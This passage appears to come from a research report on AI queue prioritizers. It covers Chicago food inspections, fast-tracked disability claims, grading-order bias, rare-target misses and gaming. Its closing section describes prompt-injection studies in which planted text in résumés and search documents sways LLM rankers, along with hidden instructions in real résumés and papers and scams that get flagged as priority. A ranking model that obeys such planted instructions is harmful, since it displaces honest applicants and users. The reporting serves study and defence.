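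The simulation also assumes that a restaurant with a violation in October would have had the same violation in September. Kannan and colleagues found that violations involving food temperature are more common in warm months, so the assumption can't always be true.

They then looked for signs that the model had worked after the department adopted it. If inspectors were reaching violations sooner, inspections prompted by complaints should have found the same number of problems as before, or fewer. Instead, both routine and complaint inspections found critical violations more often after January 2015. The department's staff said that changes they had made to the inspection program after feedback from the state could explain the increase. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) mentions inspector turnover as another possible explanation. The test is indirect because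 the rate of violations doesn't measure how early inspectors found them. The result doesn't show that the model failed, but it leaves the city's claim without support from real operations.

The share of inspections that find violations is also a poor way to compare tools. Chicago tried FINDER, which used Google users' searches and locations to spot restaurants that might be making people ill. Inspectors found violations at 52.3% of the places it flagged, compared with 22.7% in routine inspections. But FINDER led to only 132 inspections, while routine inspectors made 9,495 in the same period and couldn't choose just the worst places.

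### Who would have waited longer

In *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked which parts of Chicago gained from the model's order. They repeated the city's simulation on 16 periods of 60 days and compared nine regions.

Under their real schedule, inspectors found violations at about the same time, on average, in every region. Under the model's schedule, detection was slower than the citywide average in five of the nine regions, and at least 10 days slower in two of them. The model moved inspections forward for most restaurants in the north and center of the city, including those without violations, because the Purple group of inspectors worked mainly in those areas. The researchers also compared restaurants that more than one group of inspectors had visited, and concluded that the gap between groups came from the inspectors and not the restaurants.

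If violations were found a week earlier on average than under the real schedule, as in the city's test, the two regions that were 10 days behind the model's average would have been about three days worse off than under the real schedule. The other three slow regions may have been no worse off. The order was still unequal, but by this report's definition, fewer of the inspections were deprioritized than the regional comparison suggests.

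Retraining the model without the inspector groups reduced the differences between groups but didn't clearly fix the regional ones, probably because other features also vary with the inspector. Two simpler changes worked better. One kept the original model but ignored the inspector when calculating each restaurant's score. The other sorted each inspector group's inspections separately, which made the differences between purple and brown inspectors negligible. With either change, inspectors would find violations somewhat more slowly.

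Some of that speed may not have been achievable. The city's simulation let purple inspectors do nearly all their work at the start of the two months, which would have left them overworked in September and idle in October. Sorting within groups avoids this because each group makes the same number of inspections a day as before.

The simulation also assumes that inspectors eventually reach every business, which they didn't. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's audit, *OIG Finds Only 43.9% of Restaurants and Similar Establishments Received All Required*, found that in 2015 only 43.9% of high-risk businesses got both of the inspections the law required. Only 24.8% of low-risk businesses got the one inspection they needed in two years. The audit doesn't attribute these shortfalls to the model. But when inspectors are so far behind, a business with a low score can go without a visit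 that year. Comparing average delays among completed inspections leaves out these missed visits, which are the worst outcomes.

### Fast-tracked disability claims

The US Social Security Administration has run a prioritizer nationwide since 2008. Its model flags new disability benefit claims that seem very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, according to the agency's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*. A flagged claim goes to an experienced examiner within one working day, while other claims may wait until an examiner is free. Examiners apply the same medical standard to both, so the flag is meant to affect only timing.

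The model is built to find claims that are easy to approve and doesn't directly estimate how much an applicant would suffer from waiting. Many of those claims come from gravely ill people, but someone who is close to losing their home and has a complicated medical history may get no flag.

Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, published figures for both groups, which few operators of prioritizers do.

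| Fiscal year | All cases (millions) | Share flagged | Average time, flagged (days) | Average time, unflagged (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.62 | 6.3% | 25 | 95 |
| 2017 | 2.32 | 6.7% | 25 | 93 |
| 2019 | 2.22 | 7.4% | 26 | 100 |
| 2020 | 2.10 | 7.1% | 27 | 113 |

When the pandemic disrupted the agency's work in 2020, unflagged claims took 13 days longer than the year before and flagged ones took one day longer. Queueing theory predicts this pattern when capacity falls.

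The gap between the groups ranged from 66 to 86 days over these six years. Ordering doesn't explain all of it, because the model picks claims whose evidence is easy to get, and those would have been quicker even under FIFO. The figures also don't show how long unflagged claims would have taken without the fast track.

The average wait over all claims in 2015 was about 91 days. If ordering caused the whole gap in waiting times between flagged and other claims, and both kinds took equal work, then by the conservation law everyone would have waited about 91 days under FIFO. The fast track would then have saved flagged applicants 66 days and made the others wait about four days longer. The added wait was probably shorter than that, since both assumptions exaggerate it.

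Koudou and Dely also report death rates, which show that the model does find people with little time left to live. Among adults who applied in 2015 and eventually won benefits, 32.1% of those with flagged claims died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others.

But there were almost 17 times as many unflagged adult claims. If the agency had approved nine in ten flagged claims and a third of the others, about 36,000 people with flagged claims and about 31,000 with unflagged ones would have died within a year. These approval rates are only illustrative, and nobody could have foreseen all of those deaths. The agency also has a second fast track for listed severe conditions and gives priority to claims that mention a terminal illness, so some unflagged applicants may have had a quick decision anyway. Even so, a large group with a low death rate can contain nearly as many urgent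 cases as the prioritizer catches.

### What longer processing did to applicants

The death figures don't show whether waiting caused any harm. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) measured one kind of harm using claims the agency decided in 2005, before the fast track existed.

The researchers estimated the effect of waiting by comparing applicants assigned to slow examiners with applicants assigned to fast ones. Simply comparing people who waited a long time with people who didn't would be misleading, because difficult claims take longer and may come from people who are less able to work. Within each office, the agency assigned claims to examiners more or less at random, after accounting for the type of impairment and any terminal illness. The average claim took about three months, and an examiner slower than 90% of colleagues took 1.9 months longer than one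 faster than 90%. Slow examiners approved about as many claims as fast ones, so any later difference between their applicants should come from the wait.

An extra 2.1 months of initial processing reduced the share of applicants who later earned a substantial income from work by 0.36 percentage points, or 3.5%. It cut average annual earnings by $178, or 5.1%. The effect was concentrated among people whose first application succeeded. For them, each extra month lowered employment by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year, and the effect lasted at least six years after they applied.

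The likely explanation is that applicants stay out of work to protect their claims, then find it harder to return. Their skills may fade, employers may be wary of long gaps, or they may lose the wish to work. Autor and colleagues tested this using a rule that new beneficiaries must wait five months from the start of their disability before benefits begin. Under this rule, the timing of a decision within those five months shouldn't affect how long anyone stays out of work. They found no significant effect for applicants who heard within that period, but for those who heard later, each extra month of waiting cut employment by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

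This study gives much stronger evidence of harm from delay than the other records do, and it allows a rough estimate of how much the fast track harms other applicants. If fast-tracking flagged claims delayed the rest by four days, about 6 in every 10,000 unflagged applicants who won benefits at the first attempt would be out of work as a result. That harm is small compared with the benefit of getting money to dying people two months sooner. However, the study measures only employment, not debt, eviction or worsening health during the wait, which may matter more to people who will never work again.

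### What the records leave out

None of these sources records how long each item would have waited in a different order, which is what a prioritizer's owner would most need to know. The disability study could still compare similar people who had different waits, because chance affected how long they waited. Records of a queue that always follows the same scores don't allow this comparison, even if they contain millions of rows.

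These records also leave out items that never reached the end of the process, which makes average delays look shorter than they are. The EU database has no entry for an illegal post that is still online, and Chicago's inspection data has no result for a restaurant that inspectors never visited.

Truong and colleagues want platforms to report when they detected a post or received a notification about it, along with its views and reshares. Researchers could then separate the time a post spent in the queue from the time before it entered, and estimate how many people saw it while it waited. If platforms also included each item's score and queue position on arrival, researchers could check whether low-ranked reports waited longest and how many of those turned out to be serious.

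### Whether the law covers ordering

Some laws regulate delay directly. Truong and colleagues explain that Germany and Austria used to give platforms 24 hours to remove clearly unlawful posts and a week to deal with less obvious cases. France passed a similar law, but its Constitutional Council struck it down because platforms would have had no time to wait for a judge. The DSA requires platforms to handle notices "in a timely manner" and to remove illegal content "expeditiously", but sets no fixed deadlines. Platforms must also give reasons for each restriction on a user's content, including a demotion in the feed. Leaving someone's report at the bottom of a moderator's list isn't such a restriction, so it produces no entry in the database.

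Laws on automated decisions fit prioritizers less well, because the owner can say that a person made every decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If an examiner reads every claim, the final decision isn't solely automated.

The ranking itself might still count as a decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when choosing whether to sign a contract. By the same reasoning, a low rank could be a decision if nobody ever opens the file as a result. This is harder to argue when everyone eventually gets a review. An applicant would have to show that the delay had a significant effect, which is difficult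 without knowing how long they would have waited otherwise.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses explicitly includes systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services and systems that triage emergency patients. It also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits. Ordinary content moderation and restaurant inspections aren't on the list.

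A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm and, for example, only performs a preparatory task for someone else's assessment. An agency could argue that sorting files is preparatory, so a tool that only sorted claims by type of form might be exempt. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their health or finances. A European version of the Social Security fast track would probably count as high-risk because it would predict a claim's success from the applicant's medical details.

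These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. The new date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices.

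## Experiments on how order affects the people who review

The evidence so far concerns how long items wait. Other studies look at whether reviewers judge the sixtieth item on a list differently from the first.

### Lower marks for work graded later

The largest study of this, *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (Pei, Wang and Li, 2023), used grading records from a large public university in the US. Canvas is coursework software that, by default, shows graders their students' work in alphabetical order by surname. The researchers compared work at different positions in each grader's sequence, adjusting for students' past grades, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. Their main comparison covers about 4.4 million pieces of work.

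The table shows how marks at each position differed from marks for the first ten pieces, in standard deviations. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of −0.21 is a loss of about two points.

| Position | All work | Without the latest submissions | Order unrelated to surname | Graded from Z to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
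| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

Graders' comments also became more negative and less polite, even after adjusting for the mark. Students whose work was graded late in the sequence were slightly more likely to ask for a regrade, which suggests that graders were becoming less accurate and not just better at spotting mistakes.

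Grading in alphabetical order puts the same students last every time. When graders followed it, students whose surnames began with A had an average position of 8, and those with Z had an average position of 40. The size of the penalty is unclear. The study's text gives a loss of 0.15 standard deviations for students with surnames from U to Z, but its chart shows a loss of less than 0.02. The smaller figure fits the other results better, because applying the drops in the table to each group's positions gives a gap of only about 0.04 between surnames from A to E and those from U to Z. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, puts the loss for the U to Z group at about 0.6 points out of 100.

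When graders worked from Z to A, the surname pattern reversed. Students late in the alphabet did better than when the order was unrelated to surname, and students early in the alphabet did worse. Differences in ability between the two groups can't easily explain this reversal, so it is the study's best evidence that position in the grading order affects marks.

### How a non-random order can imitate an order effect

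The other comparisons are weaker because the work itself may have influenced when graders reached it. Students who hand work in late are often graded late, and their work may be worse. Excluding the latest tenth of submissions reduced the drop at the end of the sequence from 0.21 to 0.18. The "unrelated to surname" group wasn't truly random either. Position in its sequences had little correlation with surname, but some graders may have skipped long or confusing essays and returned to them at the end.

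If a grader changed a mark, the study also used the time of the change to set the student's position in the grading sequence. A student who complained and got a new mark would therefore move to the end of the sequence, so some of the link between late positions and regrade requests may exist because the requests caused the late positions.

When a prioritizer orders the queue, it is easy to mistake a change in the items for a change in the reviewers' judgement. Suppose moderators work through 100 reported posts, sorted from most to least likely to be a violation, and remove nine of the first ten but none of the last ten. Consistent moderators would produce this pattern because the first posts were more likely to be violations, but it may look as if they became more lenient as they got tired. To detect a real change in judgement, researchers have to compare similar items at different positions,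 ideally by assigning the positions at random.

The grading study also can't show how other reviewers' judgments would change. Graders became stricter, but a moderator or a doctor might become less willing to act. Pei and colleagues think fatigue is the likely cause, though they also cite research showing that people judge each item against the ones before it. If that happens in a sorted queue, a moderately urgent message could look minor after several emergencies.

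### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

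The two main reasons seem to be that when targets are rare, people stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in places they never looked at closely. Requiring stronger evidence is often sensible. If only one scan in a thousand shows a disease, most ambiguous shadows are harmless, and reporting all of them would send many healthy people for further tests.

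Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested experienced breast radiologists during their ordinary work. The researchers gave fictitious identities to 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, and slipped them into a hospital's screening list over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only slightly, from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, who didn't know which cases were part of the test. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

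The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% compared with 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

Rarity probably explains much of the gap, but the two settings also differed in other ways. A false alarm in the clinic would worry a real patient and lead to more tests, so radiologists might have reported more cancers in the laboratory even if cancer had been equally rare there. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed and explain why a cleaner test is impractical. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with a realistic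 cancer rate would require them to read thousands of healthy scans.

People can be much worse at detecting very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) studied people playing a game in which they looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of targets that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of targets that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The 2014 paper also found that detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced the detection rate by a similar amount.

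In all of these studies, people searched images. The effect may be weaker for messages and tickets, because reading an email doesn't require finding a small shape in a cluttered picture. Readers could still come to expect that nothing at the bottom of the inbox is urgent.

### Why a good prioritizer makes urgent items rare at the bottom

A prioritizer that works well leaves few urgent items at the bottom of the list. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 items are urgent, and the prioritizer flags 1,000 items, including 450 of the urgent ones. Urgent items make up 5% of the unsorted list, 45% of the flagged items and only 0.56% of the unflagged ones. If the prioritizer still flagged 1,000 items but caught 490 of the urgent ones, the share among unflagged items would fall to about 0.11%.

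The baggage-screening results allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the miss rate changes linearly with the logarithm of prevalence, passing through 7% at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%, reviewers would miss about 20% of urgent items in an unsorted list, 8% of those in the flagged group and 33% of those in the unflagged group.

| | Urgent items | Share that reviewers miss | Urgent items missed |
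|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted list | 500 | 20% | about 102 |
| Flagged group | 450 | 8% | about 34 |
| Unflagged group | 50 | 33% | about 17 |

By this estimate, sorting halves the number of urgent items that reviewers miss, from about 102 to 51, because most urgent items are now in a group where reviewers expect to find them. But an urgent item that the prioritizer ranks low waits longer, and then has a one-in-three chance of being closed as routine, instead of one in five. The true chance could be higher, because the features that led the prioritizer to rank the item low may also make it look harmless to a person.

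None of these experiments used a list sorted by AI, so the size of the effect in a real queue is unknown. Evans and colleagues' method could measure it. Researchers could insert the same known urgent cases near the bottom of some sorted lists and at similar positions in unsorted ones, then compare how many the reviewers found in each. Keeping the positions similar would separate the effect of rarity from that of fatigue.

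The effect also depends on how reviewers work through the queue. If a radiologist arrives in the morning to a sorted backlog, the last hour may contain only healthy scans. In a live queue that staff keep up with, new flagged items keep appearing among the low-ranked ones. Over a whole day, reviewers see the same mix of items as they would under FIFO, with one item in ten still flagged in this example. They would then face a low-prevalence task only if they could tell which group an item came from, which a label lets them do.

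### "High priority" and "no finding" labels

A reviewer who sees a label may trust a wrong "no finding" or dismiss a correct warning. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied second readers of breast scans when an AI could act as the first reader. The second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The first reader had also missed 32 of these. The AI had correctly marked the other 13, but the second readers rejected its marks.

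The 13 rejections show that a correct flag doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The 32 shared misses are harder to interpret, because the second reader may have relaxed because the first had found nothing, or the cancer may have been so faint that anyone would probably have missed it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to show similar readers the same scan with a correct label, a wrong label and no label.

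Labels may also affect how long people look. In the Singapore hospital study, radiologists using AI-drafted reports spent a median of twelve seconds on X-rays the AI labelled normal. A normal report needs little editing, but twelve seconds leaves little time to notice something the AI missed. The time saved is a benefit only if radiologists still check the image, and turnaround times don't measure whether they do.

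### How Reddit moderators choose what to review

Experiments usually give people one item at a time in a fixed order, but at work people often choose the order themselves. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 volunteer Reddit moderators who together look after more than 400 communities. These moderators review a queue of posts and comments that users have reported or automatic filters have caught.

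Of the 106 moderators who used the queue, 56 described working straight through it at least some of the time. Some started with the newest items because those discussions were still active. Others started with the oldest, either because it was "the fairer option", as one moderator put it, or because they didn't want to leave legitimate posts stuck in a filter. Several said that the order didn't matter as long as they cleared everything. That is reasonable when the load is light. One moderator said that clearing a queue of up to 150 items took less than ten minutes, so even the last item wouldn't wait long once the moderator had started.

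Other moderators set their own priorities. Some began with users' reports because a person had taken the trouble to complain, while others began with filtered posts because the filter might have silenced someone by mistake. One moderator advised newcomers to put human reports first but personally started with a tab that combined both kinds. Some cleared the easy cases, then worked through the rest from oldest to newest, moving severe cases up. The study's title comes from a moderator who compared reports to smoke alarms and looked for clusters, since several alarms together probably mean a bigger fire. A prioritizer that scores each report separately would miss that signal.

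Four moderators didn't use the queue at all. Some found it inefficient, some got too few reports to need it, and some preferred to moderate while browsing like any other member. More than 84% of respondents at least sometimes left the queue mid-review to look for context, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history. Some also left hard cases for a colleague, so an item at the top of the queue can still wait if everyone finds it difficult.

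About three-quarters of the moderators had experienced a "collision", in which two moderators worked on the same item at once. Some avoided this by starting from the middle or the opposite end of the queue. A strict priority order could make collisions more common by sending everyone to the same item first, unless the software reserves each item for one person.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed moderators about what they do but didn't observe them, and people may describe their habits as more orderly than they are. The survey also can't show which strategy leads to better decisions or less harm.

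### How clinicians work through their inboxes

In *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, Apathy, Hicks and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 primary care clinicians at MedStar Health, a US health system, and observed them answering real messages. The researchers hoped to learn how clinicians prioritize so that software could copy them, but found that most of the clinicians' methods had little to do with urgency.

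The inbox had a "Priority Items" section where staff could put urgent messages, such as critical laboratory results, and most clinicians looked there first. Patients couldn't send messages to it directly. In the rest of the inbox, six of the 11 clinicians didn't prioritize and generally worked from top to bottom or bottom to top. They had to answer every message eventually, so they saw sorting as extra work. One clinician went through documents first, then test results, then messages from patients.

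Gatto and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that doctors tend to read messages in the order shown, which is part of their case for sorting inboxes by urgency. The interviews support this claim for about half of a very small group. A prioritizer could change who gets an answer first from those clinicians without changing their habits, but because they read in the order shown, they wouldn't correct a bad ranking.

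Other clinicians would partly override the ranking. Several dealt with quick messages first and put off those that needed thought. One request for a specialist for a patient's mother had waited six days because the clinician was still thinking about it. Taking quick messages first follows the cμ rule if delay is equally harmful for every message. But a message describing several worrying symptoms may need a prompt answer that takes time to work out, and ranking it first won't help if the clinician skips it.

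### Showing scores, splitting batches and mixing priorities

Reviewers could decide about an item before they see its score, so that a wrong "low priority" label can't influence them. The software would still use the score to set the order. Hiding only the low labels wouldn't work, because people would soon learn that an item without a flag is probably routine. But some labels contain useful information, such as where on a scan the AI found a bleed. For emergencies, it makes sense to show the flag immediately, because spending a few seconds on an independent judgement may do more harm than good. For everything else, the software could reveal its findings after the reviewer's first decision and let them change it.

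Reviewers also need an easy way to change a decision. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that when targets are rare, some errors happen because people get into the habit of answering "nothing here" too quickly. Reddit's queue makes these mistakes harder to fix, because an item disappears after a moderator's first action, even if they meant to do more. Keeping recently closed items on the screen for a few minutes would help and would take little work.

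Shorter batches are worth trying because marks in the grading study were already lower in the second group of ten and fell further with each later group. Pei and colleagues suggest limiting how many students each grader handles. Splitting 60 essays among three people would keep each person's work within the first 20 positions. It is less clear whether one person could get the same benefit by taking breaks, because the study didn't test this.

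Changing the order can stop the same people from always coming last. The Boston College Center for Teaching Excellence advises instructors to grade forward through the alphabet on one assignment, backward on the next, and from the middle on a third. A prioritizer can't do this with its whole list without defeating its purpose, but it could shuffle low-ranked items whose scores are nearly equal, with a cap on how long any of them can wait. Shuffling stops small and possibly meaningless score differences from deciding whose item gets the least attention, though it doesn't make the reviewer less tired.

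Mixing urgent items into the low-ranked ones would make reviewers more alert, but using real urgent items would delay people who need help. Test cases avoid this delay. In the example with 9,000 unflagged items, adding about 420 urgent test cases would raise the share of urgent items from 0.56% to 5%. At six minutes each, the test cases would add 42 hours to the 900 hours of real reviews. If reviewers then missed 20% of the 50 real urgent items instead of 33%, they would find six or seven more.

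Laboratory evidence gives reason to doubt that inserting test cases would work so well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect in seven ways, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials with many targets and telling people how they had done, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known positives was no better than having two people screen each case. Test cases should therefore come in bursts with immediate feedback, and the organization should check whether they help before relying on them.

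Incentives may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets made people faster and more accurate at finding rare ones, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Many workplaces create the opposite incentive by judging staff on the number of items they close, which encourages people to hurry through the bottom of the list, where mistakes are least likely to be noticed.

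Organizations should also avoid permanently assigning the same people to the unflagged queue. Someone who reviews only unflagged items would see about one urgent item in 180 and might go days without finding any. Rotating staff between the flagged and unflagged queues would give everyone regular practice at recognizing urgent items, without making any flagged item wait longer.

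## Demonstrations and reported cases of gaming

Gaming means changing an item, a label or a record to alter its rank or a queue statistic without changing the real need. A shop that writes "urgent" above a message about a shoe sale is gaming the ranking, but a plumber who writes it above a message about a leak is not, because the leak is urgent.

Senders can move their own items up the ranking, and adversaries can try to keep theirs low so that nobody looks at them. Outsiders can flood a queue so that everything else drops in rank. Staff can change records or treatment to satisfy a rule. The evidence for these tactics is uneven, and much of it comes from tests or scattered reports.

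| Case | Who does it | Effect or aim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in invented résumés and search results | Researchers, playing the sender | Raises an item | Controlled tests |
| Hidden text in real résumés | Job applicants | Meant to raise their own item | Measured pattern, effect unknown |
| Hidden instructions in academic papers | Authors | Meant to win a better review | Anecdote |
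| Scam messages marked as priority | Scammers | Raises their own item | Anecdote |
| False "action required" subject lines | Marketers | Meant to raise their own item | Anecdote |
| Invented posts and empty code about a software flaw | A security vendor's data scientist | Raises one flaw | Test on one item |
| Switching to flaws that defenders rank low | Attackers | Meant to avoid attention | Prediction only |
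| Fake or empty exploit code | Many people, for various reasons | Adds to reviewers' work | Measured pattern |
| Treatment that raises a transplant patient's priority | Doctors | Raises their own patient | Measured pattern |
| Departures just before a four-hour deadline | Hospital staff | Meets the target | Measured pattern |

### Text planted in résumés and search results

In prompt injection, the sender of an item plants text in it that a language model may mistake for an instruction. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. In the first test, all ten applicants had five years' experience. They added one sentence to one résumé, which either praised the applicant or told the model how to rank them.

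With either sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the résumé about four places higher on average. The average place among ten is 5.5, so the applicant usually ended up first or second. With GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, the praise mostly had no effect, but the instruction raised the résumé in about six trials out of ten.

The researchers then gave five of the ten applicants ten years' experience. They conclude that differences in quality limit manipulation, and that weaker applicants only occasionally overtake stronger ones. But their figures for DeepSeek seem to show a larger effect. The instruction raised less experienced applicants by 6.5 places on average. Their average place before that was at worst 8, which is what it would be if all five were at the bottom, so the instruction brought it to 1.5 or better. Praise had much less effect in this test and failed in most trials.

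The benefit of planting text almost disappeared once about eight of the ten applicants had done it. The benefit has to shrink as more applicants plant text, because they can't all be first, but the harm to each of the others grows. Suppose a model always puts résumés with planted text at the top. If one applicant in ten plants text, that applicant gains 4.5 places on average and the others lose half a place each. If eight do, they gain an average of only one place each, while the two honest applicants lose four each. Baxi and colleagues didn't measure these losses, and measuring only the cheaters' gains could wrongly suggest that the problem goes away as more applicants cheat.

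In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models that rank search results. Each model picked the most relevant of two or four documents. The researchers then planted text in a document the model hadn't picked and asked again. The larger models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, switched to that document in most trials. Flan-T5, an older family of models with a different design, switched in about 3% of trials.

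In a second test, the models reordered 100 search results, and the researchers planted text in every irrelevant one. Llama-3.3-70B's NDCG for the first ten results fell from 0.73 to between 0.07 and 0.30, depending on the wording and position of the text. This was worse than the 0.51 scored by ordinary keyword search, a much simpler method that the language model was supposed to improve on. The larger of two Flan-T5 models stayed at about 0.69.

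Few real attackers could alter every irrelevant document, so this is close to a worst case. Flan-T5's resistance is encouraging, but earlier researchers had developed the planted text against other kinds of model, and text tailored to Flan-T5 might work better. One of the smallest models, Gemma-3-1B, was also unaffected in the second test, but only because it already ranked documents so badly that the planted text could hardly make its rankings worse.

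None of these studies tested messages to doctors or support tickets. But the inbox sorter that Gatto and colleagues built also compares items in pairs, so a patient's message with planted text might win comparisons it should lose. The studies also didn't include the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may resist better, but Yin and colleagues found that larger and more capable models were generally easier to sway.

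### Hidden text in real résumés and papers

Job applicants do try this. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ, some dating back to 2019. About 1% contained text that software could read but a person couldn't see.

In more than 90% of these résumés, the hidden text was a list of skills or other credentials, with no instruction to the model. Based on the researchers' percentages, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. Most of this gaming is therefore a newer version of keyword stuffing. Some of the hidden keywords date from 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés.

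Zhang and colleagues describe a noticeable increase over the past year or two. But in the dataset that covers the longest period, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers caught on.

The 1% figure is also rough. When the researchers checked flagged résumés by hand, they estimated that about 14% of the flags were mistakes, caused by things like decorative text. They found no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés, but that result is consistent with as many as 3% of unflagged résumés having some. They had no data on hiring decisions, so they couldn't tell whether the hidden text helped anyone. If an applicant's résumé drops down the list, a person may never read it, so the harm to the applicant can be more than a delay.

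In 2025, some academic authors tried something similar by using prompt injection to influence the peer review of their papers, according to Zhang and colleagues, who describe the few reports of real incidents as largely anecdotal. These authors wanted better reviews rather than earlier ones, so the case is more relevant to AI that judges papers than to AI that orders them. But an editor who used the same model to decide which submissions to read first would be vulnerable to the same manipulation.

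### Scam messages and marketing emails

In 2024, Reddit users noticed that Apple's new software was marking scam emails as priority, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence is marking phishing scams as priority emails*. Crikey's *Apple’s new AI feature rewords scam messages* (2025) reported more examples after Apple released the feature in Australia. One man's iPhone had highlighted a fake notice about his income tax. Jeremy Howard, an honorary professor at the University of Queensland, posted a screenshot of another scam marked as priority. Apple didn't respond to Crikey's questions.

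These cases are anecdotal. The AI Incident Database's *Apple Intelligence Allegedly Flags Scam Messages as High Priority* lists five press reports, but at least two rely on Reddit posts. Screenshots show that the mistake happens, but they don't show how often. Measuring that would require sending the software a large set of scams and ordinary messages and comparing how many of each it promoted.

The scammers may not have been trying to influence Apple's software. They wrote about unpaid taxes and closing accounts long before phones ranked messages, because a false deadline makes people act without thinking. Software that looks for deadlines will tend to promote the same messages. This is harmful even if the scammers didn't intend it, because the scam gets a prominent place and an apparent endorsement. Daswin De Silva, an AI professor at La Trobe University, told Crikey that the software's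 summaries add to the danger by removing clues that help people recognize a scam.

In MarTech's *Gmail’s AI Inbox may redefine deliverability*, six marketers discuss how to reach people whose mail Google's Gemini model summarizes and ranks. Most of their advice is harmless or even helpful. They suggest putting the main point in plain words, describing images in text so the AI can read them, and sending emails that are useful to the recipient. If an airline moves a gate change from a picture into a sentence, Gemini can rank the email more accurately and the passenger benefits too.

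One marketer predicted that others would disguise promotions as bills, events or tasks. Another, Gabby Kustner of Customer.io, said this had already started. She had just received a sales email with the subject line "Action Required: Pausing Campaign", although she had no campaign to pause. This is a single anecdote, and salespeople were writing misleading subject lines well before AI inboxes existed.

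A reasonable test is whether the change gives recipients a truer idea of what they need to do about the message, as clearer writing does and a false deadline does not. Some tactics are harder to classify. MarTech also recommends sending sequences of emails to build a record of engagement, because Gmail may favor senders whose mail people open. Those emails can be entirely accurate and still gain the sender priority for future messages that may not deserve it.

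### The EPSS test

Security teams know of far more software flaws than they can fix, so many use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) to decide which to fix first. It estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in use in 2024, which drew on 1,477 features, including whether anyone had published code for exploiting the flaw on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and how many Twitter posts mentioned it. The system did not filter out posts by bots.

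Jacobs and colleagues recognized that someone could manipulate those two sources. They had no evidence that anyone had done so, and they expected the variety of other data to limit the effect.

In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024) tried to game a system that ranks security flaws. He picked a flaw from 2017 that had few mentions on Twitter and no exploit code on GitHub. He used ChatGPT to write posts about it, then created a GitHub repository named as if it contained an exploit, with only an empty file inside. The flaw rose from the 41st percentile to the 51st.

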